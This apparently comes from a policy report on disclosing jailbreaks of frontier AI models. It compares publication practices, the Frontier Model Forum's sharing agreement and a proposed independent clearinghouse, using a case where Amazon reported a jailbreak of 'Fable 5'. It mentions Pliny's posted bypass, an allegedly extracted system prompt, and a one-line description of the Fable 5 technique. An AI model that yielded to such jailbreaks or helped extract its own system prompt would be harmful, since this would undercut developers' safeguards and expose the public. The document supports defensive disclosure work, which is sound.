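| Practice | Example | What became public | Who can check it |
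|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt posted at once | "Do Anything Now", which early ChatGPT users passed around | The whole text | Anyone, including attackers |
| Report that withholds details | GAO's tests of four chatbots | The time taken and the kind of plan obtained | GAO, and to some extent the companies it briefed |
| Summary in a system card | UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | Its breadth and the six hours of expert work it took | OpenAI and UK AISI |
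| Confidential report | Amazon's paper on Fable 5 | Other people's descriptions | Amazon, Anthropic and officials with access |

Full publication best lets others check a claim, but many public posts are incomplete. Pliny posted the disputed bypass of Fable 5 and then, according to VPNCentral, published what Pliny called the model's internal system prompt. Anthropic has not confirmed that the prompt is authentic. Posts like these attract attention but don't establish whether the jailbreak worked.

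A finder can put pressure on developers without publishing any prompts. FAR.AI's leaderboard does this by naming models and estimating what each would cost to jailbreak. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, which makes it hard for a company with a poor result to argue that better safeguards are impractical. Outsiders still have to trust FAR.AI's measurements, but they can compare them with other testers' results.

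A technique reported confidentially can still become public. Amazon has not published its paper, but on the evening of 12 June Anthropic announced that the technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Willison (2026), who quoted the statement, could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 p.m. Eastern time and lost access at 9:59. For about an hour, people could read a description of the technique and try it. Anthropic evidently thought this was harmless, but if the officials who had just restricted the model were right about the danger, releasing the description while the model was still available was a serious mistake.

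### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers have one formal arrangement for sharing jailbreaks with each other, a voluntary agreement that all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

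- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as groups that try to gain unauthorised access to models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. These include improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. A company may not, for example, use a competitor's jailbreak report in its marketing.

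In an early example, the Frontier Model Forum helped to notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Going through the Forum is much easier for a finder than contacting each company separately, but Anthropic was itself a member.

Governments don't receive information through the agreement. In the May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum said it was still exploring what it might appropriately share with governments. In slides of the same title for a NIST workshop two days later, it said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), described the channel as private in testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June, eight days before the order on Fable 5. Members can brief officials themselves, but none of the nine permitted purposes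 mentions telling a government about another member's model. A company that learned of a jailbreak through the Forum might therefore be unsure whether it could tell a government. Amazon didn't have this problem in June because its own researchers had found the jailbreak.

It is unclear how much the members use the agreement. The Future of Life Institute (2025) said so in November 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 didn't resolve the question. The update reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. But it gives no figures for how many jailbreaks the members shared, how many of them worked on a second company's model, or how long the repairs took. The Forum could publish these figures without revealing any technique, and could break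 them down by severity using its own proposed scale.

The Forum's membership is also a limitation. In May, its list did not include SpaceXAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers. FAR.AI found that SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of four leading models to jailbreak. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier developers. This could help more than closer cooperation among its current members, some of which already have the strongest safeguards.

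Competition law makes expansion harder. Rivals that meet privately to discuss their products can face accusations of collusion, so the Forum built legal protections into its agreement. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, August 2026) supports a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. A clear exemption for sharing jailbreaks and fixes would be useful, provided it didn't cover agreements about prices or release dates.

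### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

In their August 2026 AI Frontiers article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe changes that developers could make immediately and a new institution that would take longer to build.

Under one proposal, developers would narrow the NDAs that people who find jailbreaks have to sign. Finders would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a reasonable period has passed. They could also report the jailbreak to governments and to any other developers whose models it affects. Reporting programmes would run all year and cover both hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

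Developers would also publish the rubric they use to rate severity, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it. Ideally, a finder who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the decision in its published statistics. A company that regularly underrated jailbreaks would then damage its reputation.

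The new institution would be an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which Gold Eagle doesn't handle. It would check finders' identities, accept their reports and rate each report on a common scale. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that gave developers reasonable time to respond. Once the embargo ended, it would help finders publish and would pay them from a fund that developers financed. It would also publish how often each model was jailbroken, how severely, and how long the fixes took.

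| | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | Usually one developer | All affected developers and relevant government bodies |
| Deadline | Usually none | A limited embargo, with no set number of days |
| Protection for finders | Depends on the programme | Narrower NDAs, public credit and payment |
| Enforcement | The developer decides | Appeals, published statistics and possibly mandatory deadlines later |

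The proposal is strongest on who should receive reports, because a single submission would reach every affected developer and nobody would have to rely on a company to tell the government about its own failure. The identity checks are a reasonable precaution, but they would put off some hobbyists who prefer to stay anonymous.

It is weaker on deadlines, because "reasonable time" could mean two weeks or a year, and developers would press for the longer period. A default of 45 days, with extensions that the clearinghouse had to explain publicly, would be much harder to abuse.

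Barton-Cooper and Gleave's list of reforms doesn't include a promise not to sue finders or close their accounts, though developers could easily add one. Without it, anyone who reports a jailbreak to the clearinghouse also gives the developer evidence that they broke its usage policy.

Developers could refuse to join the clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope that regulators will eventually use it as a basis for mandatory deadlines. Until then, the main sanction is embarrassment, which works better on companies that market themselves as safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask developers to say they will adopt a shared severity scale if their competitors do the same. This could help with willing companies that don't want to go first, but it would do little about a company that sees weak safeguards as a selling point.

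### Leaks, liability and limited staff

The most serious objection to a clearinghouse is that it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Sharing each jailbreak widely adds to the risk. If 20 organisations received every report, and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 33%.

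These figures are invented, but the risk is real. It isn't entirely new, because developers already keep such collections and Forum members have exchanged them. The clearinghouse could also store less. It needs the prompts while it rates a jailbreak and coordinates a fix, but afterwards it could keep only the rating, the dates and the results of retests. The developers could hold the prompts for future testing. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool described earlier, avoids central storage, but it doesn't rate reports or coordinate embargoes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse might also host shared data for training classifiers. That would be the riskiest part to build, and could come last.

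Developers may also worry about liability, because a dated report in someone else's files would help anyone who later sued them for failing to act. This worry could discourage companies from joining. But the outside record would also remove a reason to ignore reports, since it would exist whether or not the developer replied. The safest course for a company that did join would be to fix the problem quickly and document the work.

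The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing arrangement triggers legal reporting duties. It recommends keeping mandatory reports for serious incidents and leaving near misses to voluntary channels. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply with such duties, so its preference for voluntary sharing is unsurprising, but lawyers probably would advise a company to say less if every conversation could become a regulatory filing. A legislature could address this by declaring that a report to the clearinghouse is not an admission of fault, while leaving companies liable for ignoring the report.

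Governments may lack the staff to handle the reports they receive. The Forum also notes that a system for receiving reports doesn't give anyone the capacity to act on them. Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreaks. An official who spent half an hour on each would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to review them all. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, the clearinghouse would do this sorting before it notified officials. That answers most of the objection, but the clearinghouse would then need enough staff of its own, including experts in hacking, biology and chemistry.

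It is also unclear which governments are "relevant". Inception worked on models from American, French and Chinese companies. A clearinghouse in the United States would have to decide whether to warn the French and Chinese governments, and export law might limit its choices. According to Luta Security, the first version of the controls on intrusion software would have required export licences for some of the urgent sharing that vulnerability disclosure depends on. Any new controls on AI models would therefore need an explicit exception for jailbreak reports from the start.

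### Who should hear first?

Reporting a jailbreak to the developer first alerts the people who can fix it fastest. They can check their records for signs that somebody has already used it, and they may be able to tighten a classifier within days. But the developer can also play down the finding or not tell officials about it.

Telling the government first makes sense if the developer has ignored earlier reports or the finder has reason to think it would conceal the problem. It also gives official testers a chance to reproduce the jailbreak before the developer changes anything. But officials can't repair the model, and attackers could use the jailbreak while officials keep the finding to themselves.

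In June 2026, Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy raised it with officials, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios reports that Amazon called officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share its report. So when the government contacted Anthropic on Friday, the company already knew about the jailbreak. It apparently didn't know that officials had heard about it, or that they considered it a threat to national security.

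If Amazon had told the government before telling Anthropic, Friday would probably have gone worse. Anthropic's staff would have had to understand the technique, compare it with other models and answer the White House within the same few hours. The government might have had slightly more time to test an unchanged system. According to iClarified (2026), a technology news site, security researchers tested Amazon's findings before officials decided on the restrictions. They had only about a day, and the site doesn't identify them or specify what they tested.

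If Amazon had instead given Anthropic a few weeks before telling officials, Anthropic might have had a new classifier ready by then, and the controls would have been harder to justify. But officials might have found out sooner anyway, since at least five other companies also contacted them. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic could also have treated the delay as a cover-up. And if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials believed, the public would have been exposed to it during the delay.

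Sending the same written report to Anthropic and the government at the same time would have had the best chance of changing the outcome. Anthropic could have begun comparing Fable 5 with other models on Thursday, and CAISI could have run the prompts while the model was still online. Anthropic would also have had a night to consider a temporary pause. That might have prevented the order, because officials objected to Anthropic's response at least as much as to the jailbreak.

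Simultaneous notice would not have removed the distrust between Anthropic and the administration, or the disagreement about whether the finding was serious. It also matters which officials are told. Jassy called officials who had to ask somebody else, but a report to CAISI would have reached people who could test the finding. If a jailbreak seems broad or gives attackers new abilities, the finder should therefore send the same report to the developer and to government testers on the same day. For a minor bypass, telling the developer is enough. A finder who can't tell which kind they have can often get a first indication in an afternoon by giving the same task to a few other models.
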